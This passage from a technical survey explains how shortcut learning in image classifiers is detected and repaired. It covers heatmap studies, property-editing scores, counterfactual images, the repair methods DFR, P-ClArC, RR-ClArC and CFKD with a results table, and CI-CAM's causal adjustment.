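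A user who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one. On those images, heatmaps from normal networks and from networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such heatmaps would not alert the user to the networks' reliance on the tag. But these figures are hard to interpret because two normal networks trained from different random starts would also produce somewhat different heatmaps.

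In a separate study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for classifiers that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any kind of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. Among participants who had been warned, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. It fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a user-specified concept.

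All four heatmap methods use gradients, so the results don't show how RISE or Ablation-CAM would perform. Masking should produce fewer false alarms about the tag, because hiding a tag that the network ignores should barely change the score. It would help less with the blur, because even a correct heatmap of the background shows only where the cue is, not whether the network responds to blur, colour or scenery.

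Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, question how much the similarity scores mean. In a simple test case, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct explanation. They instead trained a second classifier to guess, from a single explanation, whether the network behind it relied on a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and they tested the classifier on 60 networks it had not seen, where random guessing would be right half the time.

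The detector guessed correctly from heatmaps of networks that recognise simple shapes 80 percent of the time when the cue was a small square in the corner, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise over the whole image. On images of the affected class that did not contain the cue, accuracy was between 84 and 90 percent. Heatmaps can therefore carry information about a shortcut even when the cue is absent, though Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't see it. The detector also had the advantage of learning from 70 networks with the same shortcut, which a user who doesn't know the shortcut can't do.

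### Changing fur colour and adding patches

Some shortcuts are properties, such as colour, that have no location of their own. A heatmap that highlights a cat's fur doesn't show whether the network responds to its colour or its texture. Penzel and Denzler change one property of a photograph in small steps and record the network's output at each step. Their score is the average size of the change per step:

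$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big|\nabla_x f(I_x)\big|$$

Here $I_x$ is the photograph with the property set to $x$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of values tried. The method uses differences between outputs to estimate the gradient with respect to the property, so it needs only forward passes.

One experiment compared a network trained on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs with two biased networks, one trained on dark cats and light dogs and the other on light cats and dark dogs. An image-editing model gradually darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog. Both biased networks switched their prediction to the animal that had the darker fur in their training data, while the unbiased network still predicted "dog". Darkening the background instead changed no network's prediction.

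In this example, the change of answer was more informative than the score, which was similar for the biased networks (0.0109 and 0.0110) and the unbiased one (0.0099). The statistical test did not help either, because it found every effect significant, including those of the background. Over all the test photographs of dark cats, the scores separated the biased networks (0.0047 and 0.0031) from the unbiased one (0.0015) more clearly.

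In a public archive of skin-lesion images, colourful patches appear in pictures of harmless moles, so a network can learn that a patch means "harmless". Penzel and Denzler tested for this known shortcut by blending such patches into pictures of melanoma. For ResNet18, the score was 0.00531 after training on biased data and 0.00061 after training without patches. On average, the patches changed the biased network's answer from melanoma to harmless.

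They also tested how well different methods predict whether an edit will change the network's answer. For the network trained on dark cats, their score was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for the sliding square, 61.4 for Grad-CAM and 58.6 for LIME. The comparison favours their score because it already measures how the output changes during the edit, whereas the other methods had to predict this from the difference between two heatmaps. More importantly, someone has to name the property first, so the method can confirm a suspicion about fur colour but can't suggest one.

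### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a realistic version of a photograph, changed just enough that the network labels it differently. If the counterfactual image keeps the dog but turns the snow to grass, the network probably relies on the snow. Masking can only remove cues from a photograph, but a counterfactual image can also add them.

Delzer and Bender describe a smile-detection network that had learned to use a watermark. One counterfactual image changed the person's mouth into a smile. They call this a true counterfactual, because people would agree that the label should change. Another left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark more opaque, which is a false counterfactual and a sign of a shortcut. Unlike a heatmap, the pair of images shows which property of the watermark matters.

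Most methods for making such images follow gradients through an image generator, which is slow. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a gradient-free method that is up to 2,000 times faster. It converts the photograph into a list of numbers $z$, moves it along one direction $v_k$ from a prepared dictionary, and turns the result back into an image:

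$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

The method ranks the directions by how often such edits change the classifier's answer. For a transformer-based classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, high-ranking directions included graffiti and railway tracks. The most active direction in these photographs, "trains", did not help explain the decision, just as a fur filter can be active without affecting the "husky" score. The images also showed that the name "tracks" was misleading, because that direction represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. A person then had to decide which directions were spurious.

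Some counterfactual methods would hide a shortcut. Qiao and colleagues penalise changes to factors that they consider spurious, while acknowledging that the network may rely on those factors. If a classifier used snow to tell huskies from wolves, their method would tend to keep the snow and alter the dog. The result may usefully show how a husky differs from a wolf, but it would misrepresent how this classifier distinguishes them.

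### Removing a shortcut

Delzer and Bender compared ways of repairing ResNet-18 networks under difficult conditions. In most of their datasets, the shortcut matched the label in 98 percent of only 1,000 images, which left eight training images for each exception, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark. The repairs work in different ways:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which the cue and the label are unrelated.
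- **P-ClArC** removes the cue's direction from the activations inside the network.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- **CFKD** generates counterfactual images, asks a teacher to judge them, and retrains on the false ones with their original labels.

The first column of numbers in the table shows ordinary accuracy on validation images that contain the same shortcut. The remaining numbers are average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue.

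| Task and shortcut | Ordinary accuracy before repair | Before repair | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background | 97.5 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile; watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 92.0 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer; hospital's colour cast | 99.0 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
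| Follicle stage; size | 89.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

A classifier can score well in validation while relying on a shortcut. The cancer classifier was right on 99 percent of the validation images, but it did little better than guessing once the colour cast no longer matched the diagnosis.

CFKD did best on four of these five tasks, but it had information the other methods lacked. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. DFR was at a disadvantage on the first four tasks because it had only 32 images for retraining. On the fifth, with 372 images of follicles, it came close to CFKD.

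P-ClArC is the closest of these repairs to the interventions on filters. If $a$ is the network's activation for an image, $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the cue, and $z$ is the average activation for images without the cue, the method replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)$$

For example, if snow corresponds to the first of two numbers, then $a = (5, 2)$ and $z = (1, 3)$ give $(1, 2)$. The snow component takes the value it usually has for snowless photographs, and the rest is unchanged. This resembles mean ablation, but it works along a direction that can involve many filters, so it can remove a cue that no single filter represents. If a genuine feature shares part of that direction, the method removes part of that feature too.

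All of these repairs except CFKD require labels for which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels automatically by clustering heatmaps, but got no usable ones for four of the nine dataset versions. They doubt whether someone who didn't already know the shortcut could repeat some of the successes, because those took so much tuning.

Pruning a network by filter ranking may not remove shortcuts, because ordinary pruning deletes the filters that matter least to accuracy. If the test photographs contain the same shortcut as the training photographs, a snow filter ranks near the top and pruning keeps it. One could instead delete filters that contribute nothing on photographs an expert has checked, but this could also remove genuine features that those photographs happen not to show. Bender and colleagues mention a method, EGEM, that prunes shortcuts before anyone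 has identified them.

Retraining after pruning could undo the repair, since the network may learn to detect snow with its remaining filters. Delzer and Bender give a similar warning about P-ClArC and recommend freezing the layers before the projection during any further training.

### "Causal intervention" in CI-CAM

In *Knowledge-guided Causal Intervention for Weakly-supervised Object Localization*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2023) use the term "causal intervention" for something other than an intervention on a network's weights. They want to draw boxes around objects using a network trained only on image labels. Because most photographs of fish also show water, the CAM heatmap for "fish" can spread into the water and make the box too large.

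Their CI-CAM network treats the context as a common cause that links the image features $X$ to the label $Y$, and corrects for it with Pearl's backdoor adjustment. In simplified form,

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c)$$

where $c$ is a context. Suppose a certain shape is a fish 90 percent of the time in water and 50 percent of the time elsewhere, and 90 percent of the photographs with this shape show water. The ordinary probability of "fish" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. If water and other settings are equally common overall, the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the shape no longer benefits from usually appearing in water.

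CI-CAM approximates this sum during training. It pools typical contexts for all the classes, averages them with equal weight per class, and combines the result with the feature maps before classifying the image again. This adjustment estimates the effect of an intervention without performing one, so no filters or weights are removed from the trained network.

CI-CAM's heatmaps explain a network that Shao and colleagues trained to depend less on context. A tighter outline around the fish may mean that this network relies less on water, but it doesn't show whether an existing classifier relies on water.
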